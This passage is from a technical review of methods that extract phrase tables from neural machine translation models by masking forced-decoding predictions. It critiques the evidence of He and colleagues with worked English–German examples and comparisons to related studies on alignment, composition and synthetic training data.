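which is the condition in *Inferring Shallow-Transfer Machine Translation Rules from Small Parallel Corpora* (2014) with simpler symbols. The mask adds a second condition, that $m_j = 1$ for every *j* from *c* to *d*. In practice, He and colleagues replace each missed word with a placeholder, run the ordinary extraction program and delete all the pairs that contain the placeholder.

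Finally, they estimate probabilities by relative frequency, as in SMT, but count only the occurrences that are left.

Apart from the mask, this is still the standard pipeline. *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026) describes the same steps for Pnar, a language of north-east India, with phrases of up to seven words. It also computes lexical weights, a second score for how well the individual words in a phrase pair translate each other.

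Alignment tools of this kind usually give each word in one of the languages at most one link, so developers align the corpus once in each direction and merge the results. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) starts with the links found in both directions, which are the most reliable. It then adds links found in only one direction, as long as each connects at least one word that had no link.

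### A four-word example

Suppose an English–German model has trained on the pair *the house is small* and *das Haus ist klein*, and the alignment links the words one to one. Each sentence contains ten runs of neighbouring words, and each English run forms a consistent pair with the German run in the same position. In forced decoding, the model predicts the first three German words correctly but ranks *winzig* (tiny) above *klein*, so the mask is 1, 1, 1, 0.

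| English | German | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the | das | kept |
| house | Haus | kept |
| is | ist | kept |
| small | klein | dropped |
| the house | das Haus | kept |
| house is | Haus ist | kept |
| is small | ist klein | dropped |
| the house is | das Haus ist | kept |
| house is small | Haus ist klein | dropped |
| the house is small | das Haus ist klein | dropped |

The miss removes four pairs and leaves six. A miss in the middle of the sentence removes more pairs because more runs include that word. If the model had missed *Haus* instead, it would have removed six.

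The mask is also more likely to remove long phrases than short ones. If the model predicted 70% of tokens correctly and its errors fell at random, a three-word German phrase would survive in 34% of cases and a seven-word phrase in 8%. Part of any difference between short and long phrases in these tables could therefore come from the mask. Comparing the real survival rates with those expected from random errors would show how much.

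The mask also changes the probabilities of the pairs that survive. Suppose the whole corpus contains ten phrase pairs whose English side is *small*, with these invented counts:

| German | Count in corpus | Probability | Count after masking | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| klein | 6 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.83 |
| gering | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.17 |
| wenig | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.00 |

*Wenig* disappears because the model ranked another word first both times. *Klein* lost one occurrence, but its probability rises because the other translations lost a larger share of theirs.

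The figure of 0.83 is not the probability that the model itself gives to *klein*. A model that had copied the corpus frequencies exactly would give *klein* 0.6, *gering* 0.2 and *wenig* 0.2 in all ten sentences. *Klein* would always rank first, so only its six occurrences would survive, and the table would report a probability of 1. That is a fair description of what this model would output if it always chose the most probable word, but it leaves out the 40% of the probability that the model gives to *gering* and *wenig*. Averaging the model's own probabilities for the three words over all ten sentences would recover this information.

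He and colleagues also remove phrase pairs that occur only once in the training data, which cuts their English–German table from 76 million pairs to 9 million. Most of the rules drawn from attributions also occurred only once, so both approaches start with a lot of weak evidence, which the phrase table leaves out.

### Tracking the table during training

To test whether such a table reflects what a model has learned, He and colleagues tracked it during training. They trained Transformers for 100,000 steps on English–German text from WMT 2014 and English–Japanese text from WAT 2017, a workshop on Asian translation. They saved each model after every epoch (one pass through the corpus). During the first epoch, they saved it every 200 steps and extracted phrase pairs only from sentences the model had already trained on. For each saved version, they compared the NMT model's BLEU score with three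 measures of its phrase table.

One measure is the number of distinct phrase pairs, but this overstates growth because the pair *the house* / *das Haus* adds little to a table that already has both word pairs. When Koehn et al. raised the maximum phrase length from three words to seven, using 320,000 sentence pairs, their table grew from 2.0 to 5.7 million pairs but the translations barely improved. He et al. therefore also tried to rebuild the reference translations from the table and measured the percentage of target tokens they could recover. Finally, they put the table into an SMT system, kept the system's other parts fixed and calculated its BLEU score.

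All three measures rose with the quality of the NMT model. The table shows their correlations with the model's BLEU score, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Measure of the phrase table | English–German | English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Number of phrase pairs | 0.975 | 0.988 |
| Target tokens recovered | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| BLEU of an SMT system using the table | 0.956 | 0.908 |

He et al. also repeated the training with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights. At every epoch, three runs shared more than 85% of their phrase pairs.

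### Why the correlations prove less than they seem to

These correlations are very high, but that is easy to get during training. Most things a network learns improve quickly at first and then level off, and any two curves of this shape will correlate. For example, if one quantity closes half of the remaining gap to its maximum between checkpoints and an unrelated quantity closes 30% of its own gap, their correlation over the first six checkpoints is 0.98.

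The set-up of the first epoch probably adds to the effect. He and colleagues extracted phrases only from sentences already used in training, so they searched more text at each checkpoint, and the table could grow even if the model did not improve. Extracting every table from the same sentences would remove this problem.

A more demanding test would correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next, or compare finished models. When He and colleagues compared finished models, the results were mixed. Extra training data improved both the translations and the table, but moving from their medium-sized network to their largest one improved only the translations.

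Even a convincing correlation would be evidence for the table as a whole, not for its individual rows. To test the rows, a researcher could compare phrase pairs that the mask kept with pairs it removed that are about as frequent in the corpus. If the table is right, the model should use the kept pairs more often when translating new sentences.

The phrase pairs are extracted from the model's training text. He et al. call the surviving entries "memorized" phrase pairs, and some may be memorised in the narrow sense that the model can reproduce them only in the training sentence they came from. Running the whole procedure on held-out parallel text would separate these from phrase pairs the model can use more widely.

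The agreement between random seeds is more persuasive, since it shows that the table does not depend on one particular training run. But the three tables share a corpus and an alignment, which would produce some overlap between any three models. A phrase pair that occurs a thousand times also needs only a few correct predictions to enter all three tables, so the overlap among rare pairs would be more informative than the overlap across all pairs.

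### Which source word gets the credit

The extraction assumes that when the model predicts a target word correctly, it has translated the linked source word. But the model may have relied largely on the target prefix. If it predicts *gentlemen* after *ladies and*, the prediction is marked correct in the mask and attributed to *Herren* in the table, even though Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that this prediction depended heavily on the prefix.

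A model's choice of target word often depends more on a word in the target prefix than on any source word. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, applied prediction difference to every target word in their test data, also with forced decoding. For about three in ten target words, the highest-scoring prefix word scored higher than any source word, both from Chinese to English and from German to English. In *Zheng He is a world famous navigator*, for example, the article *a* has no counterpart in the Chinese, and the model's choice of it depended mostly on *is*.

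A correct guess from the prefix doesn't mean that the model has failed to learn the translation. It may well have learned that *Herren* means *gentlemen*, but the prediction is poor evidence for it. A stricter mask could require the prediction to depend on the linked source words:

$$m'_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_j = 1 \text{ and } P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x) - P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x \setminus A_j) > \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

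Here $x \setminus A_j$ is the source sentence with the words linked to $y_j$ set to zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. This formula is a suggestion, not part of the published method. If the stricter table were nearly the same as the original, the prefix would be a minor concern. If it were much smaller, many of the original entries would be there because of the model's fluency in the target language.

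The test could also measure how much of each prediction comes from the source sentence as a whole. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) calculates this share by tracing each prediction back through the network, and ALTI+, from Ferrando and colleagues, provides a second estimate. Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more data tend to rely more on the source, so the problem may be smaller for these models.

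The alignment tool also introduces errors. Li, Li and colleagues measured an alignment error rate of about 27% for fast_align on German–English and 37% on Chinese–English. On German–English, the rate was 23% for target words that depended mostly on the source and 38% for those that depended mostly on the prefix. The tool is therefore most likely to choose the wrong source word for the same target words that are most likely to receive undeserved credit.

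Wrong pairs can get into the extracted table. The one from He and colleagues, for example, pairs *winning again* with the sensible *wieder gewinnen*, but also with *gewinnen einer*, where *einer* is a form of the article *a* and nothing corresponds to *again*. The most likely cause is a wrong or missing link.

Human-made links would not remove every mismatch, because a model can reach the right word by relying on a different source word. Li, Li and colleagues took the source word with the highest prediction difference as the one the model relied on. When this word agreed with the human links on German–English, the model predicted the reference word 76% of the time. When it disagreed, the model was still right 64% of the time, and 62% for target words that depended mostly on the source. Prediction difference can pick out the wrong word, for example when two source words carry the same information.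 Even so, the gap is small enough that a correct prediction is only weak evidence of which source word produced it.

*Mask-Align* (2020) sorts target words into four groups by whether the prediction and the alignment are each right. In one of its examples, two alignment methods based on translation models linked *tokyo* to *1968* in the source instead of to *tokio*. Sorting the extracted phrase table's entries this way, on a sample with human-made links, would show how many combine a correct prediction with a wrong link.

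The SMT system's BLEU score cannot reveal this problem. Koehn and colleagues compared phrase tables from more and less accurate alignment models and found little difference in translation quality. A system can thus get a good BLEU score even if its phrase table contains many wrong entries, because its language model helps it avoid them.

The external tool may also be unnecessary. Li, Li and colleagues had annotators align 200 Chinese sentences with their model's English translations. On these translations, prediction difference, which relies on the model's own scores, had an error rate of 20%, compared with 25% for fast_align. However, the phrase-table method uses only reference translations, and on those prediction difference had an error rate of 42%, compared with 37% for fast_align.

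### Mistakes and synonyms that cannot enter

Using reference translations also limits which words the table can contain. Suppose an English–German model has wrongly learned to translate *small* as *schmal*, which means narrow. When the model predicts *schmal* in forced decoding and the reference has *klein*, the prediction counts as a miss and the mask removes *klein* from the table. The procedure does not record the wrong prediction, so a reader can see that *small–klein* is missing but not that the model learned *schmal* instead. A false entry gets in only if the reference contains the same error or the alignment tool makes a wrong link.

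The method also counts a correct translation as an error if it differs from the reference. In the German–English example about the Commission, the reference has *adopted*, but the model might predict *accepted*. This mismatch would remove five of the sentence pair's 14 phrase pairs, including *angenommen–adopted*. The table does not show whether the model is unable to translate *angenommen* or used a synonym. The pair *angenommen–accepted* can enter the table only through another sentence whose reference uses *accepted*.

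The remedy is to build a second table from the model's own translations. Shi, Zettlemoyer and Wang (2021), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Unsupervised Bitext Construction and Word Alignment*, developed a suitable procedure for a different purpose, the production of bilingual dictionaries. In one version, they translate ordinary text in both directions with CRISS, a model that learned to translate without parallel text, and align its output with the input. They then score each pair of a source word *s* and a target word *t*:

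$$\rho(s,t) = \frac{\mathrm{mat}(s,t)}{\mathrm{coc}(s,t) + \lambda}$$

The numerator counts how often the aligner links the two words one to one, and coc(*s*,*t*) counts how often they appear in the same sentence pair. The constant $\lambda$, set to 20, penalises rare pairs, which is gentler than deleting everything that occurs once. A pair linked in its only joint appearance scores 1/21, or about 0.05, while a pair linked in 180 of 200 joint appearances scores 0.82.

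Shi and colleagues compared their dictionaries with reference dictionaries for 12 language pairs. Dictionaries from CRISS translations had an average F1 score of 58.5 out of 100. Using translated sentence pairs found in existing text instead raised the average to 64.8 and the Russian–English score from 51.8 to 68.0. Translation errors and the model's limited coverage of rare words could explain part of that difference. Translation errors are noise in a dictionary, and Shi and colleagues go on to filter the entries, but someone who wants to explain the model should keep the errors.

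Building both kinds of table for the same model would show how much the reference-based table leaves out. Annotators could sort the pairs that appear only in the other table into synonyms, real mistakes and alignment errors. If real mistakes were rare, the reference-based table would be a good summary of the model's vocabulary despite its one-sided design.

### Lexicons and rules from language models

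The mask could also work on a language model that translates, as long as researchers can see its top prediction at each step. But they would have to choose the parallel text themselves, because a general language model did not learn to translate from a single set of sentence pairs. The resulting table would contain only the phrase pairs from that text that the model can reproduce.

A simpler approach is to ask the model to translate each word. Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2023) did this in *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models*, using 18 models and prompts such as "The German word X in French is". They checked the answers against dictionaries for 20 directions between English, French, German, Italian and Russian. The best model, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, was right 49% of the time without examples. Its score rose to 60% when the prompt included the translations of five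 related words.

The rise shows how much an elicited dictionary depends on the prompt. In another test, the same model translated the Croatian word *gušter* as *lizard* only after seeing the translations of five other animal names. For the Italian word *eventuale*, adding examples to the prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one, apparently because the model copied a word from the prompt. These models are several generations old and their scores are out of date, but a dictionary drawn from a current model would also need to be checked with different prompts.

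Questions about single words may also measure something other than translation ability. Of the five model families that Li, Korhonen and Vulić tested, only mT0 was trained to translate sentences. mT0 derives from mT5, but its largest model scored 38% with examples, compared with 53% for the largest mT5 model.

*SLoW* (2025) keeps the words in context. Its prompt asks ChatGPT to translate an English sentence and then list every word of the translation with its English meaning in brackets. For the sentence about the house, the list might contain *klein (small)*. This entry resembles a row of a phrase table, and the list can include errors that no reference translation contains. But ChatGPT generates the list after the translation, and the entry could be correct even if *small* had little to do with the choice of *klein*. One could test the entry by removing or replacing *small* and translating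 the sentence again.

Other researchers have extracted rules from language models outside translation. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared a small model trained on children's stories with rules based on word counts in its training data. A rule covers up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each one, ignores it or allows any token in its place. For example, the rule for any word followed by *loved to* predicts *play*, as the model did after *Roxy loved to*. For each prediction in 100 new stories, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule's top choice matched the model's in 78% of cases.

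That figure depends on picking the rule after seeing the model's output. A single rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest match of up to seven tokens in the training data, agreed with the model in only 57% of cases. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations. An extracted phrase table has the same limitation as an SMT phrase table, because it does not determine which row the model will use.

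Nguyen also trained the model five times on reshuffled data and found that the rules worked best where the five versions made similar predictions, even in contexts that were rare in training. By analogy, the phrase pairs that appear in all three of He and colleagues' runs may be the most dependable part of the table, though the team did not test this.

Some rules describe what prevents an output. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to predict when a feature (a recurring pattern in an attention head's output) becomes active. One type of rule promotes an output, as when a Canadian city later followed by *speaks* promotes *English*. Another type records exceptions, such as *Montreal* followed by *speaks* suppressing *English*.

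About 100 promoting rules were enough to describe most of the features well, although the fit was worse in higher layers. To look for exceptions, Friedman and colleagues searched the network's weights for a word that attracts more attention than the promoting word but suppresses the feature. They found such words for more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer. These exceptions are hard to find by reading examples in which a feature is active, because those examples usually don't contain the suppressing word.

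A phrase table built from correct predictions has the same limitation. If *river* stops a model from translating *bank* as *Bank*, the table can list both *bank–Bank* and *bank–Ufer*, but it doesn't record the effect of *river* unless that word is in the same phrase as *bank*.

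## What the extracted phrase tables show and omit

Despite these limits, researchers can use extracted tables to compare models, or two stages of the same model, by the phrase pairs each can reproduce. He et al. made several such comparisons for English–German. The table score is the BLEU score of an SMT system that uses the extracted table, and the model score is the NMT model's own BLEU score.

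### Short phrases come first

To see what a model learns early, He and colleagues sorted the phrase pairs by length, word order and the links between their words. A pair is monotone if its German phrase directly follows the translation of the preceding English phrase. Otherwise, the two German phrases are swapped or separated by other words.

During training, the number of simpler pairs approached its final value sooner, with short phrases ahead of long ones, monotone pairs ahead of reordered ones, and one-to-one links ahead of more complex ones. The number of short phrases correlated closely with the model score as both rose (0.992). He et al. compare this to curriculum learning, in which developers deliberately train a model on easy examples first.

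The mask's bias against long phrases would produce part of this pattern by itself. Suppose a model predicts all words equally well, with an accuracy of 50% early on and 70% at the end of training. Phrases with *n* German words would then have reached this share of their final survival rate at the early stage:

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.7}\right)^n$$

The chance of predicting every word in a phrase correctly is 71% for one word, 36% for three words and 9% for seven. Long phrases would therefore seem to be learned late even if the model learned every word at the same pace. One-to-many links have a similar disadvantage, since the model has to predict at least two German words correctly. The result for word order is better evidence, because the mask ignores the neighbouring phrase. Monotone pairs may still be more frequent in the corpus, which would give them more chances to enter the table.

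He and colleagues followed each learned pair for at least six epochs after it entered the table, and about 80% never dropped out. The other 20% don't necessarily represent lost knowledge, because a rare pair can drop out when two almost equally probable words trade ranks. A common pair can drop out only if the model misses it in all, or all but one, of the sentences that contain it. Breaking the 80% down by frequency would show which case is typical.

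### Half the phrase pairs, the same score

He et al. also compared the base model's table with one built from the raw training text, after removing from both tables the pairs that occur only once. They then split the raw table into the pairs the model kept and the pairs it discarded.

| Phrase pairs | Occurrences used for the probabilities | Number of pairs | Table score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the training text | All | 17.5 million | 17.91 |
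| Pairs the model kept | Correctly predicted ones | 9.0 million | 17.90 |
| Pairs the model kept | All | 9.0 million | 17.32 |
| Pairs the model discarded | All | 8.5 million | 4.50 |

They conclude that the model distils the training data by discarding low-quality phrase pairs. The score of 4.50 is weak support for this, because removing the pairs the model kept also removes the usual translations of many common words. An SMT system without those translations will translate badly however good its remaining pairs are.

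For 78.2% of the discarded pairs, the English side also appears in the kept table, and 83.2% of these have a lower probability than the kept translation. About 65% of all discarded pairs are therefore less likely translations of an English phrase already in the kept table. The mask tends to remove such alternatives whether they are good or bad, as it removed *wenig* for *small* in the invented example.

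SMT researchers had already found that phrase tables contain a lot of material that the system can do without. Johnson, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Improving Translation Quality by Discarding Most of the Phrasetable*, tested whether each source phrase *s* and target phrase *t* occur together more often than chance would explain. If *C* counts the sentence pairs that contain a phrase, or both phrases, and *N* is the number of sentence pairs in the corpus, the probability of seeing at least the observed overlap by chance is

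$$p = \sum_{k \ge C(s,t)} \frac{\binom{C(s)}{k}\binom{N-C(s)}{C(t)-k}}{\binom{N}{C(t)}}$$

Keeping only phrase pairs with *p* below $e^{-20}$ removed almost 90% of the pairs from tables based on European Parliament proceedings, in most cases without lowering BLEU. When a long phrase pair is removed, the system can build the same translation from shorter pairs, which often have more evidence to support them.

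The comparison with He and colleagues isn't exact, because most of that 90% were pairs seen only once, which He and colleagues had already removed. On German–English, a threshold that removes roughly the pairs seen once left 16.7% of the table, and the stricter threshold left 13.4%, a further cut of only a fifth. Selecting pairs with the neural model cut a table that already lacked one-off pairs by almost half. A fair control would use the significance test to remove 8.5 million pairs from the same table of 17.5 million. If the score stayed near 17.9, the neural model's selection would be no better for SMT than the significance test's.

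Small differences between table scores also need careful interpretation. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, tuned two German–English SMT systems 50 times each. The test-set BLEU scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 for one system and 0.2 for the other from tuning alone, and 0.3 from the choice of test sentences. The scores of 17.90 and 17.91 are therefore tied, since they differ by much less than this variation.

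The difference of 0.58 between the two versions of the kept table is probably real. It suggests that counting only the correctly predicted occurrences gives better probabilities for these 9.0 million pairs. But the other set of probabilities came from a larger table, so after the deletions the probabilities of a phrase's translations may add up to only 0.6 instead of 1. Rescaling these sums to 1 would show how much of the gain comes from the model's predictions.

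### Larger models with the same table

He and colleagues trained three Transformers on the same corpus, doubling the size of the vectors in each layer from one model to the next.

| Model | Parameters | Model score | Phrase pairs | Table score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 38 million | 25.45 | 7.7 million | 17.35 |
| Base | 98 million | 27.11 | 9.0 million | 17.90 |
| Big | 284 million | 28.40 | 9.2 million | 17.89 |

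The model score rises by 1.66 from small to base, and the table score rises by 0.55. The model score rises by 1.29 from base to big, but the table score doesn't change. The table therefore omits whatever made the big model better than the base one. The three tables share 7.0 million pairs, and the probabilities for these don't improve with model size either. The shared pairs score 17.53 with the small model's probabilities, 17.49 with the base model's and 17.29 with the big model's.

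He and colleagues conjecture that a larger model is better at complex patterns beyond the lexicon, such as rules for composing phrases into sentences. This would explain the result, but other explanations are possible.

The table score had almost no room to rise, since the base model's table scores 17.90 and the table from the raw training text scores 17.91. A larger model can only add pairs to the table that occur in the same text or change how often each pair is counted. The mask records only whether the reference word ranks first, so the table also doesn't reflect any gain in the big model's confidence. The big model may also be better at using its vocabulary in new sentences, which a table drawn from the training text would not show.

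Choosing better between known translations could matter as much as composition. *LexMatcher* (2024), a study of how to select training data for translation with language models, compares systems on ambiguous English words. Given one example translation, the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA chose the correct translation in 30.6% of cases in Chinese and 57.4% in German. The 65-billion-parameter version did so in 44.7% and 62.1%. A phrase table would list the competing translations for both versions without showing which one chooses better.

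### Known words in new combinations

Testing the conjecture requires phrases whose parts a model knows but has never seen together. Li, Yin and colleagues created such a test for English–Chinese in *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They trained a Transformer on 196,246 simple sentence pairs with an English vocabulary of 2,000 common words. They combined familiar parts into 2,160 compounds, such as *the dirty car he liked*, almost all of them new to the model, and put each compound into five sentences.

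The model mistranslated the compound in 27.3% of the sentences, and it mistranslated 61.6% of the compounds in at least one of their five sentences. It made no mistakes on the few compounds that appeared more than ten times in its training data. The error rate was 5.0% for compounds that appeared one to ten times and 27.5% for those that never appeared. The error rate also rose with length, from 4.5% for a determiner and a noun to 36.6% for the longest compounds.

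Adding a phrase such as *he liked* after a noun raised the error rate by an average of 19.8 percentage points, whereas adding an adjective raised it by 2.7. In Chinese, the translation of *he liked* has to come before that of *the dog*. A phrase table could contain correct entries for both phrases even if the model puts them in the wrong order.

There is little evidence on model size. *Learning to Compose Representations of Different Encoder Layers towards Improving Compositional Generalization* (2023) reports error rates on the same test for three Transformers, averaged over six runs: 29.9% with 25 million parameters, 28.4% with 35 million and 27.0% with 40 million. The error rate falls as the models grow, as He and colleagues would predict, but the effect is small, and the models differ in number of layers rather than vector size.

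*COGS* (2020) tested composition in a different task, turning English sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. All three sizes of Transformer scored at least 95% on ordinary test sentences. On new combinations, the largest averaged 20% and the two smaller ones 35% and 37%. The largest model's scores varied too much between runs for a firm conclusion, but the results do not support the idea that size alone improves composition.

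These failures come from small models trained from scratch. *Language Models as Models of Language*, a 2024 review, notes that many Transformers have since become accurate on artificial tests of composition. In the *LexMatcher* study, a fine-tuned LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters mistranslated 18.5% of the compound instances in the test by Li, Yin and colleagues. The same language model mistranslated 68.6% when it had only eight examples in its prompt. Some of these counted errors may be acceptable translations, because the automatic scoring compares each word with a dictionary based on the training set.

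Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2024) found in *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* that new sentence structures remained harder than new combinations of words for the models they tested. Learning the rules for combining phrases may therefore involve several abilities that improve at different rates.

Researchers could test this conjecture directly on the small, base and big models. They could choose phrase pairs that appear in all three tables and write two sets of sentences, one with the phrases in new contexts and one with the phrases in new combinations. If the big model's advantage were much larger on the new combinations, that would support the conjecture. A similar advantage on both sets would point to better use of context in general.

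### More text and a new domain

Developers often add sentence pairs to the training data in which one side is machine-translated. For an English–German model, back-translation pairs real German text with a machine translation into English, so the model learns from imperfect English and real German. Forward-translation pairs real English text with a machine translation into German. He et al. tried both methods, with about 4.5 million extra sentences each.

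| Base model trained with | Model score | Phrase pairs | Table score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 27.11 | 9.0 million | 17.90 |
| Back-translation added | 29.75 | 20.9 million | 19.26 |
| Forward-translation added | 28.43 | 28.0 million | 19.33 |

Back-translation and forward-translation each improved the model and its phrase table. Part of the improvement came from new probabilities for pairs already in the base table. A set of 8.3 million such pairs scored 17.67 with the base table's probabilities and 18.61 with those from the back-translation table. For a similar set, forward-translation raised the score from 17.83 to 18.30. More text gives better counts, so these gains may come as much from the larger corpus as from the model.

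But the ranking of the two techniques differs between the models and their tables. The back-translation model leads by 1.32 points, while its table trails by 0.07, which is well within the noise that Clark and colleagues measured.

Fluency accounts for at least part of the difference. In *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) had people rate French–English translations from 1 to 5. For text originally written in French, back-translation and forward-translation preserved meaning almost equally well (4.15 and 4.10), but back-translation was clearly more fluent (4.05 and 3.60). An SMT system gets most of its fluency from its own language model, and He and colleagues used the same language model with both tables.

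The test set may also have favoured back-translation. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, split a 2014 English–German test set by the original language of each sentence. Back-translation raised BLEU from 31.3 to 38.9 on sentences originally in German and lowered it from 33.7 to 32.3 on those originally in English. Professional translators preferred the back-translation system on both halves. Edunov and colleagues used 226 million extra sentences, far more than He and colleagues did, so the effect may have been smaller in the phrase-table study.

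The size of the forward-translation table is harder to interpret. He and colleagues attribute it to longer sentences, which averaged 28.4 words compared with 24.8 for back-translation. But the sentences were only 15% longer, while forward-translation added 56% more new pairs (19.6 million against 12.6 million). A more likely cause is that the added German came from a base model. A similar model probably finds such text easy to predict, so more pairs get past the mask. Using machine-made text can also let mistakes into the table, because an error that the first model makes regularly becomes part of the reference for the second.

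Fine-tuning produced the largest gap between the two scores. He et al. took the base model, which had been trained on news, and trained it for several more epochs on 160,234 sentence pairs from a speech corpus. On speech, the model score rose from 15.78 to 31.26. The table extracted from the speech corpus grew from 168,000 to 316,000 pairs, but its score rose only from 16.08 to 18.50. Most of the model's gain must therefore involve something the table score barely reflects, such as choosing words that suit the new style.

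When He and colleagues extracted a table from the original news corpus again, using the fine-tuned model, only 2.6 million of the 9.0 million pairs remained, and the table score fell from 17.90 to 4.77. They interpret this as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on new data.

The drop is strong evidence that the model's first choices changed, but weaker evidence that it lost the translations. The expected word may have moved to second place. Even a superficial difference between the corpora could have this effect. If the speech corpus wrote German nouns in lower case, for example, a model adapted to it might rank *vorschlag* above *Vorschlag* and fail the mask at every noun. Checking whether the expected word is still among the model's top few predictions would distinguish a change of preference from forgetting. A short period of retraining on news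 would also distinguish them, since a model should recover a suppressed translation faster than it first learned it.

### What a list of phrase pairs leaves out

A lexicon cannot capture some of these differences, such as the choice between the listed translations. The English phrase *the proposal* can become *der Vorschlag*, *den Vorschlag* or *dem Vorschlag*, depending on its grammatical role. All three entries are correct, but they don't determine which one fits after *Die Kommission hat*.

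A lexicon also lacks rules for composition, and joining the usual translations of the parts can give a wrong translation. *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) describes a tension between local composition, which builds a meaning from neighbouring parts, and global composition, which depends on the wider context. The German sentence *Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof* literally means "I only understand train station", but people use it to say that they understand nothing. A phrase table can store the idiom as a single entry, but it doesn't record when the literal translation would be correct.

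A phrase table cannot capture word order that spans more words than its longest phrase. In *Die Kommission hat gestern nach langen Beratungen mit den Mitgliedstaaten den Vorschlag angenommen* (the Commission adopted the proposal yesterday after long consultations with the member states), nine words separate *hat* from *angenommen*. A phrase pair covering both would need eleven German words, and the phrases in the tables of He and colleagues have at most seven. The table can pair *angenommen* with *adopted*, but the model needs another way to place the two German words correctly.

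The tables omit fluency for a similar reason. Fluency depends on how the phrases in a sentence fit together, but a table scores each phrase separately.

The phrase tables also omit most of the model's errors. Besides wrong word choices, they don't show skipped source text, repetition or hallucinations, because the model can't produce these under forced decoding. A model that often leaves words untranslated when it decodes freely could still have an excellent phrase table.

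### Why the gap is not a measure of missing knowledge

The base model's phrase table scores 17.90 as part of a complete SMT system, which has its own language model and reordering model. These add knowledge that didn't come from the NMT model and impose limits that the NMT model doesn't have. So although 17.90 is about two thirds of the base model's own score of 27.11, the scores don't show that the table contains two thirds of what the model learned.

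Changing those parts changes the score. He and colleagues followed the settings of the system described in *Edinburgh's Phrase-based Machine Translation Systems for WMT-14* (Durrani, Haddow and colleagues, 2014). Adding a huge language model to that system, without any new parallel text, raised its English–German score from 20.10 to 20.61. This gain of 0.51 is almost as large as the difference between the tables of the small and base models. Durrani, Schmid and colleagues (2014) gained up to 1.35 points on English–German by giving the system more general patterns of word choice and word order. With either improvement, the same extracted table might seem to contain more of the neural model's knowledge.

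BLEU scores don't add up like shares of a whole. With probabilities from the full training text, the kept phrase pairs score 17.32 and the discarded pairs 4.50, but together they score 17.91, not 21.82. Before fine-tuning, the table for the speech corpus scored higher than the model it came from (16.08 against 15.78), which as a share would be more than 100%.

The table scores support a comparison between two tables in the same SMT system. But equal scores mean only that the tables are equally useful to that system, which may be unable to use the difference between them.

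### When a table entry explains an output

He et al. also present the table as a way to explain individual outputs. In their example, entries such as the one pairing *hope that we finally* with *hoffe, dass wir endlich* account for parts of a German translation. But if a pair comes only from the sentence it is supposed to explain, it is in the table because the model predicted those German words there, so citing it merely restates the prediction.

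An entry is more useful when it comes from sentences other than the one being explained. Suppose the table contains *Vorschlag–proposal* from a thousand other sentences, and the model then produces *proposal* when translating a new one. The entry shows that this output fits a pattern that might not have held. If *proposal* is also the only translation listed for *Vorschlag*, the entry gives some reason to expect that word rather than another, although the table may omit synonyms that the model uses.

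If the table lists both *proposal* and *suggestion*, it can't show why the model produced one rather than the other, but a researcher can take both words from the table and compare them using prediction difference.

The model may have guessed *proposal* from the prefix without using the source word. To check, a researcher can replace *Vorschlag* with *Bericht* (report) and keep the prefix the same. If the model switches to *report*, its choice depended on the source word, as the entry implies. If it still produces *proposal*, the entry was correct as a dictionary translation but did not explain this output.

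He and colleagues also suggest tracing mistakes to phrase pairs, which could work only for errors that the model copied from its training data. For example, if the model translated *winning again* as *gewinnen einer* in a new sentence, the faulty entry in their table would show which training sentences to inspect. Correcting those sentences and retraining the model would show whether they caused the error.

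## Observing how fluency, word order and grammar are learned

A phrase table omits fluency, word order and grammar. Researchers can study these without altering the model, either by comparing its translations at different points in training or by extracting information from its layers.

### Translations from successive checkpoints

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, saved copies of their models (checkpoints) at intervals during training and examined each checkpoint's translations. Their main model is a standard Transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers. The WMT data contained 5.8 million sentence pairs for English–German and 2.5 million for English–Russian. They trained on two thirds of the pairs and kept the rest for analysis.

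They measured three things that correspond to the parts of an SMT system. They measured fluency by scoring the translations with language models built from counts of two to five consecutive words in the target-language training text. They measured translation quality with BLEU and the share of reference tokens that the model ranked first in forced decoding. To measure changes in word order, they aligned source sentences with the model's translations using fast_align and calculated how far the order had changed.

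One of their two word-order measures, the fuzzy reordering score, counts the unbroken runs of source words that stay together in the translation. The other, the Kendall tau distance, counts the pairs of words that change places:

$$\mathrm{FRS} = 1 - \frac{C-1}{M-1} \qquad\qquad K = \frac{D}{M(M-1)/2}$$

*M* is the number of source words, *C* the number of runs and *D* the number of pairs in reverse order. In the German translation of *The Commission has adopted the proposal*, the source words appear in the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4. These form three runs, so the fuzzy reordering score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Two of the 15 pairs are reversed, so the Kendall distance is 0.13. A translation that keeps the source order has a fuzzy reordering score of 1 and a Kendall distance of 0.

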